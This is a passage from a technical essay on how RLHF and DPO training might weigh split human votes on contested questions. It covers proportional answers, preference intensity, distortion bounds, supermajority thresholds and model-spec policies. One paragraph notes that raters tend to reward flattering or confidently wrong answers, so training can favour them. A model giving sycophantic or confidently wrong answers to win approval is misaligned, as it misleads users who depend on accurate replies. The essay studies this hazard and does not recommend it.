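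Calibration on pairs also doesn't determine how often the model should give a compromise. Suppose again that everyone ranks the balanced answer on meat second. The majority's view beats both alternatives by 51 to 49, and the balanced answer beats the minority's view by the same margin. Lottery voting would never give the balanced answer, because it is nobody's favourite. Preference matching with a fitted Bradley-Terry reward would give it a third of the time.

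We can't tell from the votes which of these is proportional. The shares would be the same if 98 per cent of people were spread evenly over the six possible rankings, and the other 2 per cent ranked the majority's view first, the balanced answer second and the minority's view last. About 33 per cent of that population would rank the balanced answer first. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that we can't infer people's favourites from pairwise votes, and suggest asking people to rank the responses or pick the best of several.

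### Facts, harmful views and contradictory advice

Proportional answers make little sense for questions of fact. If 70 per cent of voters know whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, a proportional model gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. Defenders of proportionality accept this limit. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, and Saunders recommends lottery voting for conflicts of interest rather than factual disputes. Developers would then have to sort prompts before training, and the sorting would be contentious. They would also need to separate conflicting values from ordinary mistakes. If the one vote in 100 for the rude email was a slip, matching teaches the model to repeat it.

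The rule also guarantees harmful views a place in the outputs. If one voter in 1,000 prefers a racist answer, the model should give it once in 1,000 times, which could be very often for a popular model. Saunders answers the political version of this objection by arguing that the Ku Klux Klan's policies are unacceptable because they are unjust, and would remain so with majority support. Developers can therefore rule out some answers first and divide the outputs among the rest. This is a good reply, but it relies on something other than proportionality to protect users from the worst answers.

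Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues offer a partial safeguard that needs no list of forbidden views. They prove that developers can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with only a limited loss of calibration. But they measure disagreement across all prompts, so a reward model that rewards ordinary views on most subjects and an abhorrent view on one could remain.

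Two people who ask the same question may also receive opposite advice, and one person who asks twice may be told first that eating meat is wrong and then that it is not. Drawing a separate reward model for each question could produce a combination of views that nobody holds. Developers can prevent this by drawing one reward model per user, or per conversation, since each reward model has a consistent ranking. The proportions across users stay the same.

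The remaining objection is that users who ask the same question can get different answers. A defender can say that this also happens to people who consult different human advisers, and that the minority's view would never appear if everyone got the same answer. But advisers usually have reasons for what they recommend, whereas here the answer depends on a random draw the user doesn't know about. Telling the user that people disagree would help, though it would also change the response that people voted on.

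Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues recommend random draws mainly for creative work and recommendations, where variety is valuable in itself. For advice, they suggest showing several views side by side. On highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer is often safer than one that reflects the population's range of views.

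## Counting how much people care

Under every rule so far, a person who barely minds which view on meat the model gives has as much influence as one who minds a great deal. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a majority should still prevail when the minority wants its option much more strongly, and he doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably protect such a minority. Equal representation of the states in the US Senate, for example, gives extra power to people in small states, who may not care more than anyone else. Willmoore Kendall and George Carey returned to this question, which they called the intensity problem, in a 1968 article.

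### A lukewarm majority against an intense minority

Suppose 51 out of 100 people favour one view on meat and would each gain 0.1 if the model gave that view instead of the other. The other 49 would each gain 1 if it gave theirs. Giving the majority's view would then produce a total gain of 5.1, and giving the minority's view would produce a total gain of 49.

A developer who knew these gains could train on their average. The minority's view is better by 0.49 − 0.051 = 0.439 per person, so training would push the model towards that view by 0.439/τ. If τ = 0.1 and the reference model gives each view half the time, the minority's view would make up 98.8 per cent of outputs, compared with 47.5 per cent under the plain share.

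In a 51–49 split, the minority's total gain is larger whenever its members care, on average, more than 51/49 (about 1.04) times as much as the majority. In general, the threshold is the odds of the vote, p/(1 − p), where p is the majority's share. On the email question, the one dissenter in 100 would have to care more than 99 times as much as each of the others. Intensity is therefore much more likely to reverse a slim majority than a large one.

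Utilitarians would give the minority's view, because they want the answer that does people the most good in total. The economist John Harsanyi defended this aim in the 1950s by imagining that you must choose without knowing who you will be. If you are equally likely to be any of the 100 people, you can expect to gain 0.49 from the minority's view and 0.051 from the majority's. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts the same aim for RLHF, with a reward model that adds up the benefits to individual users.

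Harry Brighouse, a philosopher, and Marc Fleurbaey, an economist, reached a similar conclusion in 2010. They argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. This fits some ordinary judgements, such as that strangers should have no vote on whom you marry. If people vote for whichever option benefits them more, and each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the option with the larger total benefit wins. The majority's view on meat would get 5.1 of the 54.1 weighted votes, or 9.4 per cent.

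Adding up benefits ignores who gets them. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies the benefits instead of adding them, is higher for the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

### Why vote shares cannot show intensity

Suppose people always vote for the response that benefits them more, however slightly. If each person in the majority gains 0.1 from getting their preferred response and each person in the minority gains 1, the vote is 51 to 49. It is still 51 to 49 if those gains are swapped. A transform turns only that share into a number, so it must produce the same push in both cases, although average benefit favours the minority's response in the first case and the majority's in the second.

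An even split is just as ambiguous. It can come from a population that votes at random or from one divided into two equal, settled camps. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add a third population, in which nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. They prove that no test using only anonymous forced choices can distinguish these populations, even with unlimited votes.

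Noise in the votes can help, because people who care little make more errors. Suppose that a person who gains u from a response votes for it with probability σ(su), where σ is the logistic function and s measures how sharply people distinguish better from worse. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each person separately. With s = 4.6, someone who gains 1 votes for the better response 99 per cent of the time, and someone who gains 0.1 does so 61 per cent of the time. The share for the majority's view on meat is then

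0.51 × 0.61 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.32

The intense minority wins the vote by 68 to 32 because so many of the lukewarm majority mistakenly vote against their own preference. Intensity is a bigger problem when people reliably notice and act on slight preferences.

With one kind of noise, the plain share measures average benefit exactly. Suppose that the error in a comparison is equally likely to take any value between −R and R, where R is at least as large as anyone's gain or loss. A person votes for a response if their gain plus the error is positive, which has probability ½ + u/(2R). Averaging over people gives

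p = ½ + (average gain)/(2R)

The push under the plain share, (p − ½)/τ, is therefore the average gain divided by 2Rτ, which is the utilitarian push with a different τ. With several responses, win rates rank them by average benefit, whatever the pool. This works however much people differ, because applying a straight-line function to each person's gain and then averaging gives the same result as applying it to the average gain.

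Halpern and colleagues report that no other relation between gains and votes lets developers reliably identify the most beneficial response from vote shares alone. The logistic function flattens as gains grow, so strong preferences count for too little. At s = 4.6, a gain ten times as large moves a person's expected vote only 4.3 times as far from an even split. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that when people's preferences differ, the standard training methods RLHF and DPO don't generally find the model with the highest average benefit.

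### How much benefit a method can lose

In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier, the response that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks first has an average value of 2.8, while the best response averages 6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large such losses can be. They divide the highest average benefit that any model could achieve by the average benefit that a training method achieves. The method's distortion is this ratio for the population where it is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 guarantees half of the achievable benefit. They let the number of votes grow without limit, so small samples do not cause the distortion.

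Some distortion is unavoidable because a minority may have intense preferences. Suppose there are many possible responses, and 19 per cent of people gain 1 from response a and nothing from any other. The remaining 81 per cent gain 0.1 from every response except a. With s = 4.6, the minority's consistent votes balance the majority's erratic ones, and every pair splits 50–50. Response a has an average benefit of 0.19, and the others have 0.08. If each person votes only once, nothing in the data identifies response a, and with many responses a method will almost never pick it by chance, so it achieves about 43 per cent of the possible benefit.

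Nash learning, the game described in the section on majority rule, has the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee from one vote per person. To see why, take a person who gets u from one response and v from another, both between 0 and 1. Let k = σ(s) − ½. The chance that this person prefers the first response satisfies

σ(s(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (s/4)u − kv

Now draw the first response from the Nash model and the second from the model with the highest average benefit. At equilibrium, people prefer the Nash model's response at least half the time, so the left side averages zero or more. If A is the Nash model's average benefit and B is the best model's, then (s/4)A − kB is also at least zero, which means that

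B/A ≤ s/(4k)

This is 2.35 when s = 4.6. For large s, k is close to ½ and the bound is about s/2.

| Method | Free to move from the reference model | Limited movement from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per person | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | from about s to a multiple of s² | at least exponential in s, or unlimited |

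A cap on the KL divergence limits how far training can move the model from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying a KL penalty. Their example of exponential distortion has three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone gains 1 from c, 1/s from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority gains 1 from b and nothing from the others. The comparison pool consists almost entirely of c, but the reference model almost never gives c, so training can only move the model between a and b.

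With s = 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough for b to lose to c slightly less often than a does. If a and b are rare enough in the pool, RLHF therefore scores b above a and the trained model gives b, even though a's average benefit is about 500 times as large. The distortion has no upper limit if developers can choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way instead of drawing each independently from one pool.

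This example depends on a pool that looks nothing like the reference model's outputs. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards and show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the pool matches the reference model, the distortion of this version is at most a constant multiple of s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For developers who compare the reference model's own outputs, standard training is therefore much less risky than the table suggests.

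All these bounds are worst cases, and they assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 for everyone, that everyone votes with the same s, and that voters represent users. As s grows, votes approach the error-free ones in the meat example, and even Nash learning's guarantee shrinks towards zero. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would give the majority's view in that example every time, and readers would gain 0.051 on average instead of 0.49.

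Distortion also helps little in deciding how hard to push. With a KL penalty, Gölz and colleagues compare the trained model only with models that have moved no further from the reference. If the trained model hardly moves, they compare it only with others that hardly move, so it can score well without doing people much good.

### Asking people how strongly they prefer a response

If votes can't reveal how much people care, developers can ask. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, annotators also graded how much better their chosen response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Meta built each grade into the reward model's loss as a margin, m:

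−log σ(r(y) − r(y′) − m)

With a larger margin, the winning response needs a larger lead in score to reach the same loss. Suppose the majority on meat calls its view negligibly better, with a margin of 0, and the minority calls its view significantly better, with a margin of 1. The minority's view then gets a fitted score 0.45 higher than the majority's, whereas without margins the majority's view scores 0.04 higher.

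Developers have to decide what number to assign to each grade. With a margin of 3 for the top grade, the minority's lead becomes 1.39. Meta tried both scales for Llama 2, but dropped the margin from Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

Another method multiplies each vote's loss by the strength of the voter's preference. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference project studied this and the margin method, for reward models and for DPO. In the meat example, weights of 0.1 for the majority and 1 for the minority reduce the majority's share from 51 per cent to 9.4 per cent. DPO then pushes towards the minority's view by 2.26/τ, where 2.26 is the size of the weighted share's log-odds. This method implements stakes-weighted voting, but the size of the push is not the average benefit. A regression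 like IPO's would give the average benefit if each vote's target were the voter's gain divided by τ.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, report that many preference datasets already include graded labels, which they consider easier for people to give than exact numbers. But a fitted scale can reflect more than strength of preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* finds that differences in response length can change the scale even when the stated strengths stay the same.

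*MixDPO* tries to infer how strongly people care without asking them. It lets the DPO coefficient vary from vote to vote and learns the coefficient's distribution during training. But on a single pair, the loss is still lowest when the predicted share equals the actual share. So for any given distribution, the method replaces log-odds with another function of p, and the objection to such functions also applies.

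The results are mixed. On PRISM, a dataset of votes from more than 1,500 people with varied values, a small Pythia model trained with DPO won 51 per cent of comparisons against the same model before preference training. One version of the paper's method raised that to 62 per cent. On Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the same version lowered the win rate from 69 per cent to 58. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses, so the results don't show whether people who cared more got more of what they wanted. The paper also acknowledges that its model represents people who respond more or less strongly to one shared notion of quality, which does not describe the two sides on meat.

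### Asking each person more than once

Asking people the same question twice separates random votes from settled ones. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers can measure lasting disagreement by taking the rate at which two different people disagree and subtracting the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier vote. If everyone votes at random, both rates are 50 per cent and the difference is zero. If two equal camps each vote for their own side 99 per cent of the time, the rates are 50 and 2 per cent, a difference of 48 points. A "no preference" option reveals people without a preference, whom a forced choice would hide. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated votes. Repeated votes also don't always show how much people care, because someone can vote consistently for a slight preference.

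Asking different questions can show how people trade one concern against another. Suppose one response agrees with the reader about meat but is badly written, and another disagrees but is well written. A reader who cares little about the issue will pick the well-written one. Ge and colleagues model this trade-off by describing each response as a list of features and giving each person a weight for each feature. A person's benefit from a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

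They prove that even one vote per person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit, if developers can ask about every possible combination of features. Each person's votes, averaged over all such questions, point in the direction of that person's weights. Adding up everyone's votes therefore gives the average weights, up to a constant.

This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's list of weights has the same overall length. A person who cares more about meat must then care less about something else, which can be inferred from votes on other questions.

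With one vote per person, developers still cannot tell how unequally a response treats people. If half of people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, every question splits evenly, whatever the weights are. In this model, developers can recover the full distribution of weights from two votes per person or one graded vote. They could then choose responses that avoid large losses for a few people, as well as those with a high average.

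### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence drifts towards the better response, with random jitter, until it reaches a threshold. The drift speed is the person's gain. If we ignore the timing, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With s = 4.6, a person who gains 0.1 takes on average 2.3 times as long to decide as a person who gains 1.

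Echenique and colleagues multiply each vote by a weight that depends on its response time. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the expected result equal the average gain in every population, even if each person votes anonymously and only once. The weighting depends on the threshold, which they also estimate from response times.

They tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 choices, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit was already close, pointing about 6.5 degrees away from the target, and the response-time method was about 3.6 degrees away. Response times are also harder to interpret when people compare two long texts instead of two sums of money, because a slow reader can look like someone who doesn't care. The standard preference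 datasets for language models don't record response times, so nobody has yet tested the method on them.

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, each person gets credits to spend on several questions, and casting n votes on a question costs n² credits. The first vote costs 1, the second an extra 3 and the third an extra 5. Because each vote costs more than the last, people do best to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care about each question. Someone with 100 credits who cares twice as much about meat as about email style would spend 80 credits on meat and 20 on email style, which buys about 8.9 and 4.5 votes.

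In quadratic voting, the squares of a person's votes add up to their budget, so equal budgets give everyone a list of votes with the same overall length. Ge and colleagues make the same assumption about people's weights. In 2019, Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills, which shows that people can use the method but not that the votes matched the benefits.

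### Exaggeration and comparisons between people

If stronger preferences count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the lukewarm majority on meat learns how developers use the grades and marks its view "significantly better". Every vote then has the same weight, and the majority wins 51 to 49 again. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, because the result hardly affects them, but an organised group in a public vote might. Someone who knows that developers use response times can also exaggerate by answering quickly.

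Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration, since extra votes on meat leave fewer for everything else. But voters can gain by colluding, because one person casting 10 votes uses 100 credits, while two people casting 5 votes each use only 50 in total.

Adding up benefits requires a common scale for different people, which is a harder problem. Echenique and colleagues point out that using such a scale is also the way around Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting procedure based only on rankings can meet a few basic conditions for efficiency and fairness. Each method above assumes a common scale. Gölz and colleagues give everyone benefits between 0 and 1 and the same s, Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of the same overall length, and quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget. The response-time method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it would treat a cautious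 person who decides slowly as someone who cares little.

Rough comparisons are often good enough. If one side cares ten times as much as the other, a scale that is wrong by a factor of two will still show which side cares more. But on a 51–49 question where both sides care about equally, an error of about 4 per cent in the scale can reverse the result. None of these methods has been shown to be that accurate when comparing one person with another.

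In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that legislators deciding a question of justice should aim for the more just law and not go by the strength of people's feelings. A racist's demands, for example, do not become more just because the racist feels strongly about them. Rawls was responding to the complaint that majority rule lets a fairly indifferent majority override a minority with vehement feelings.

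This objection hardly affects the email question, where a student who might fail the course has a good claim to more influence than someone who merely dislikes formal writing. It is much more serious for the meat question. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle partly avoids it, because a person's stakes can depend on how much a decision affects their interests instead of how strongly they feel. Livestock farmers might then deserve extra weight, and so might animals, which cannot vote. To set those weights, developers would first have to decide how much animals' interests count, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

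## Pushing less where opinion is split

Developers who can't settle how much each side's interests count could decline to act on the vote about meat. On this view, a majority gives them a reason to change the model only if it reaches some threshold, such as 55 per cent or two thirds. Below that, they should leave the model as it was or teach it to describe the disagreement. Leaving it alone preserves whatever leaning the reference model has, while describing the disagreement may take training.

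### A transform that is flat around one half

Let q be the required share, and let w = q − ½ be its distance from an even split. A transform that ignores everything closer than that is

Ψ(p) = p − ½ − w  if p is above q
Ψ(p) = 0  if p lies between 1 − q and q
Ψ(p) = p − ½ + w  if p is below 1 − q

With two responses, the push is zero up to the threshold and (p − ½ − w)/τ above it. Developers could instead apply the full plain-share push, (p − ½)/τ, to every share above the threshold, or give the winner the full majority-rule push, 1/τ. The table shows how often the trained model gives the favoured response when τ = 0.1 and the reference model gives each response half the time.

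| Transform | 51 per cent prefer it | 60 per cent prefer it | 90 per cent prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 52.5% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Flat to 55 per cent, then the full plain share | 50% | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Flat to 55 per cent, then rising from zero | 50% | 62.2% | 97.1% |
| Flat to two thirds, then rising from zero | 50% | 50% | 91.2% |
| Flat to two thirds, then majority rule | 50% | 50% | 99.995% |

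All the flat versions give zero push at 51 per cent, whatever the value of τ. Azar and colleagues' general objective allows these transforms, but they fail Zhang and Ranganath's stricter test, as the sign transform does.

A threshold works only if developers can tell which side of it a question falls on. Three votes always split 3–0 or 2–1, so every pair would pass a 55 per cent threshold. With 100 votes on a question where opinion truly splits 51–49, one side or the other gets more than 55 per cent of the votes about 28 per cent of the time. With 1,000 votes, this happens about 0.5 per cent of the time.

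Training with a flat transform can also change the odds between two closely matched responses when the pool contains others. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 99 to 1. If shares up to 55 per cent count for nothing and larger ones count in full, A gets no credit for its two wins, but B still gets credit for beating C. At τ = 0.1, training therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by about 5, even though a slim majority prefers A. To leave the model unchanged on a divisive question, developers have to apply the restraint to the whole prompt.

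### The case for a supermajority

Many constitutions require a supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, for an amendment. One reason is that a change may harm the people who oppose it more than it benefits the people who want it. Suppose each opponent loses L times as much as each supporter gains. The change then does more good than harm only if the odds of the vote, p/(1 − p), are greater than L, by the comparison of total gains in the last section. The share in favor must therefore exceed one half if L is 1, two thirds if L is 2, and three quarters if L is 3.

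Requiring a supermajority also prevents the abrupt reversals that majority rule allows. With a two-thirds threshold, support for a view would have to fall from above 67 per cent to below 33 before the push switched to the opposing view.

Supermajority thresholds can also prevent cycles. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than two thirds of the vote. Fewer than a third of people are on the losing side of each contest, so at least one person must be on the winning side of all three. That person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows. The same argument rules out cycles among k responses if the threshold is at least (k − 1)/k, which approaches unanimity as k grows. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that about 64 per cent is enough for any number of options, if people prefer whatever is closest to their own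 ideal and those ideals cluster suitably around a centre.

### The reference model as the status quo

The standard objection to supermajority rules is that they favour the status quo, since just over a third of people can block a change that nearly two thirds want. In politics, defenders can reply that people have made plans around existing laws, and that an earlier legislature chose them. This reply is weak for the reference model, because nobody voted for the leanings it picked up in earlier training and nobody relies on its answers before release. There is therefore little reason to set L above 1. The reply is stronger when developers update a model that people already use.

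Suppose the reference model gives one view on meat in 90 per cent of its outputs, and 60 per cent of people prefer the other view. With a two-thirds threshold, the majority's view stays at 10 per cent of outputs, whereas the plain share with τ = 0.1 would raise it to 23 per cent. The KL penalty biases the result towards the reference model under every transform, but a flat transform keeps the reference model's split on any question where the majority is below the threshold.

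Developers could choose the default deliberately, for example by first training the model to give both views equally often on contested questions. On a 51–49 split, that would be close to proportional. But they would then be deciding how the model answers those questions, which is harder to call restraint.

### Adapting the push to the question

A fixed threshold uses only the share on each pair. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of DPO that also takes account of how dispersed opinion is on each prompt. It starts from Colin Mallows's 1957 model of rankings. Each prompt has a central ranking of the possible responses, and people's rankings scatter around it. The probability of a ranking at distance d from the central one is proportional to φᵈ. The dispersion, φ, is close to 0 when nearly everyone agrees with the central ranking, and is 1 when all rankings are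 equally likely.

In the version closest to DPO, a share σ(ck) of people prefer a response to one k places below it in the central ranking, where c = −2 log φ and σ is the logistic function. The loss for each vote is −log σ(cτh), where h is the push towards the winner. Ordinary DPO is the special case where c is 1 for every prompt.

Chen and colleagues describe c as a weight that reduces the influence of votes on prompts where opinion is dispersed. At the start of training it does, because each vote pulls on h with a force proportional to c. At the optimum, however, cτh equals the log-odds of the share, so

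h = logit(p)/(cτ)

A smaller c therefore makes the final push larger for any given share. Their theorem also shows this, since it expresses the method as the log-odds transform multiplied by 1/c.

If the estimates of dispersion were perfect, MallowsPO would reproduce majority rule on two responses. The favoured response is one place higher in the central ranking, so logit(p) equals c, and dividing the log-odds by c makes the push 1/τ. The push is therefore the same on the meat question, where φ is 0.98, as on the email question, where φ is 0.10. The method treats disagreement as scatter around a ranking that everyone shares, and corrects for it. Developers who wanted restraint would have to multiply the log-odds by c instead. With two responses, this squares the log-odds, so the push at 51 per cent falls from 1/115 of the push at 99 per cent to about 1/13,000 of it.

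In practice, Chen and colleagues estimate c from the model's own uncertainty about each next token, not from votes, and scale the estimates so that they average 1. For film reviews, almost all the estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the final pushes differ from DPO's by a quarter at most. The estimates vary more for Anthropic's dialogues. But a model can be uncertain about its next token because there are many ways to phrase an answer. For example, the prompts they list as likely to cause disagreement include a request for three bullet points on teaching a child to set the dinner table. Conversely, if a model always gave the same view on meat in the same words, its low uncertainty would make the question look settled.

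The experiments show small improvements over DPO. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The version described above beat DPO 57.7 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 0.1, and 50.7 per cent with 0.5. A second version, which measures distance by counting the pairs of responses in the wrong order, won 53.3 and 54.3 per cent of the time. On prompts from two other datasets, the two versions won between 53 and 61 per cent of the time.

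With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 42.6 to 43.1 per cent, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.8 points. An automated scorer had picked the winning and losing responses for that training, so the data contained no human disagreement for the method to adapt to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet explained why the method beats DPO.

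A small simulation is more relevant to pushing less. With only 16 comparisons among five options whose rewards varied at random, DPO tended to settle on one option, while the second version kept some probability on several good ones. None of the experiments tested questions on which people's values conflict.

### Discarding near-ties

Developers can also drop close calls from the training data. Meta left pairs out of Llama 3's DPO data if annotators had graded the two responses as similar. This removes pairs that an individual annotator found hard to choose between, but not questions that divide people. An annotator with firm views on eating meat would probably grade one answer as significantly better, so the pair would stay in the data whichever side the annotator took.

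Even if developers had enough votes to identify the truly divided questions, deleting those questions would restrain the model less than a flat transform would. A flat transform keeps each prompt in training, so the KL penalty holds the model near its reference on that prompt. If the prompt is deleted, training on other prompts can change the model's answer to it. In DPO, keeping all 100 votes on a question split 51–49 may also restrain the model better than deleting them, because the 49 minority votes counteract any large push toward the majority's answer.

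### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

A 60 per cent share can come from 60 per cent support in each of two equal groups, or from 99 per cent in one and 21 per cent in the other. A threshold on p, the overall share, treats the two cases alike. Someone who worries about imposing one group's values on another would want to push in the first case and hold back in the second.

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, makes this distinction. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X models each rating roughly as

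rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm learns the positions, which usually reflect a political divide, from patterns in the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support. The note's helpfulness score rises when people on both sides rate it well. Under the standard rule, X shows the note once the score reaches 0.40 (individual ratings run from 0 to 1), and most proposed notes never appear.

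Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project applied a similar idea to a language model in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI (2023). About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. The voting platform, Polis, grouped participants with similar opinions and scored each principle by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. With two groups, 60 per cent support in both scores 0.36, while 99 per cent in one and 21 per cent in the other scores 0.21. A view on meat with 99 per cent support in one group and 1 per cent in the other scores 0.01. The polite email, with 99 per cent support in both, scores 0.98.

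Anthropic then trained a model on the highest-scoring principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on principles Anthropic had written, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

These rules require data on which votes came from the same person, or at least the same group, and the results depend on how the algorithm draws the groups. Multiplying shares gives a group of 50 people the same power to block a principle as a group of 500. A minority too small to form its own group gets no such protection. When the groups can't agree, developers default to the reference model, as they do under a supermajority rule.

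### What developers write about contested questions

Developers decide some of these cases through written guidance instead of counting votes on responses. The *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says that models should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But they should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

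Under these rules, the subject of a question determines whether the model should take a side. It should stay neutral on euthanasia even if 70 per cent of voters prefer an answer that takes a side, and should condemn slavery even if most voters don't. The size of the majority still matters within a neutral answer, because OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If opinion is split 51–49 and the evidence is similar on both sides, each view should get roughly equal space.

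OpenAI also argues that silence isn't neutral, because refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This argument resembles the objection to supermajorities, and it applies equally to leaving a model at its reference. But OpenAI lets users and developers override the neutral default in many cases. In one of its examples, the model answers as an opponent of affirmative action because a developer instructed it to.

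OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now organise it, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new version warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose", because this would replace people's judgement with the model's. A model that argued for one side on meat because 51 per cent of voters preferred it would still be using its influence on a question that society has not settled, even though it would not be deciding privately.

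Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) supports a similar policy on political and moral controversies. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. It says Claude should by default offer balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues.

Teaching a model to follow such a policy can take a strong push. Suppose the reference model gives the majority's view on meat, the minority's view and a balanced answer each a third of the time. Raising the balanced answer to 99 per cent of outputs takes a push of about 5.3 towards it over each of the others. The email question, where people are nearly unanimous, produces a push of only 4.9 under the plain share with τ = 0.1. If everyone ranks the balanced answer second, votes on the responses won't produce the 5.3 push, so it has to come from the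 written policy.

Models don't always follow the policy. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tested the company's models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias usually took the form of personal opinions, uneven coverage of the two sides, or language that intensified the user's own.

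People can also vote on a model's policies instead of its responses. In its collective alignment work, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from around the world in 2025 and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong might still vote for a model that takes no side, so people who split 51–49 on the answer to a question could agree by a large majority on how the model should handle it.

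### Are preferences the right thing to count?

Some critics think aggregating preferences is a mistake, whatever transform is used. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that alignment means matching people's preferences, and propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the standards it should meet. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preference matching but worry that negotiators with harmful values could write those values into the agreement.

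People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate responses they tend to reward agreement over correction. Raters without expertise also rely on fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality. A flattering or confidently wrong answer can therefore win by a large majority, and a supermajority threshold would not exclude it.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no vote can override. Developers should train models for competence, judged by results such as whether a treatment works, but the models must stay accurate, honest and lawful even when doing otherwise would bring other benefits. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial, even if the customer wants one. It also may not exaggerate how well a treatment works to encourage a patient to take it, even if the patient would benefit.

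This would settle some disputes that voters now decide, including factual ones about meat, such as how much pollution livestock cause. It wouldn't settle how to weigh animals' interests against human ones. Kazeev and Phan allow for what they call legitimate value tradeoffs above the minimum standard, where a model could present a range of reasonable views or let users choose a perspective. Developers would need to count preferences on fewer questions under their proposal, but it includes no threshold or transform for the rest.

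A defender of counting votes can reply that developers who stop counting still have to choose whose judgement to follow. An and Du observe that training losses act as voting rules even when their designers intend to stay neutral, and written principles act in a similar way. If a few employees decide which questions are contested and which answers are beyond dispute, they are in effect a very small electorate. Counting at least lets outsiders see how many people disagree with the result.

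Kazeev and Phan also defend their minimum standard as what people want from AI when they reflect. Developers could test that claim by surveying many people under better conditions. Kazeev and Phan have a good response for accuracy, which is that developers can check a model's forecasts against what happens without asking whether anyone approves. Developers have no such check for whether 51 per cent support is enough for a model to take a side on eating meat.

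## What a 55 per cent share measures

How much a slim majority should count depends partly on why people voted as they did, and the six views start from different explanations. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats p as the preference of a whole population, with each vote drawn at random from it. Defenders of log-odds treat p as the chance that a single voter, making the usual errors, picks the better response. Both readings fit the same votes. The example here is a share of 55 per cent, and a survey of a thousand people is large enough to distinguish that from an even split.

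### Four sources of a split vote

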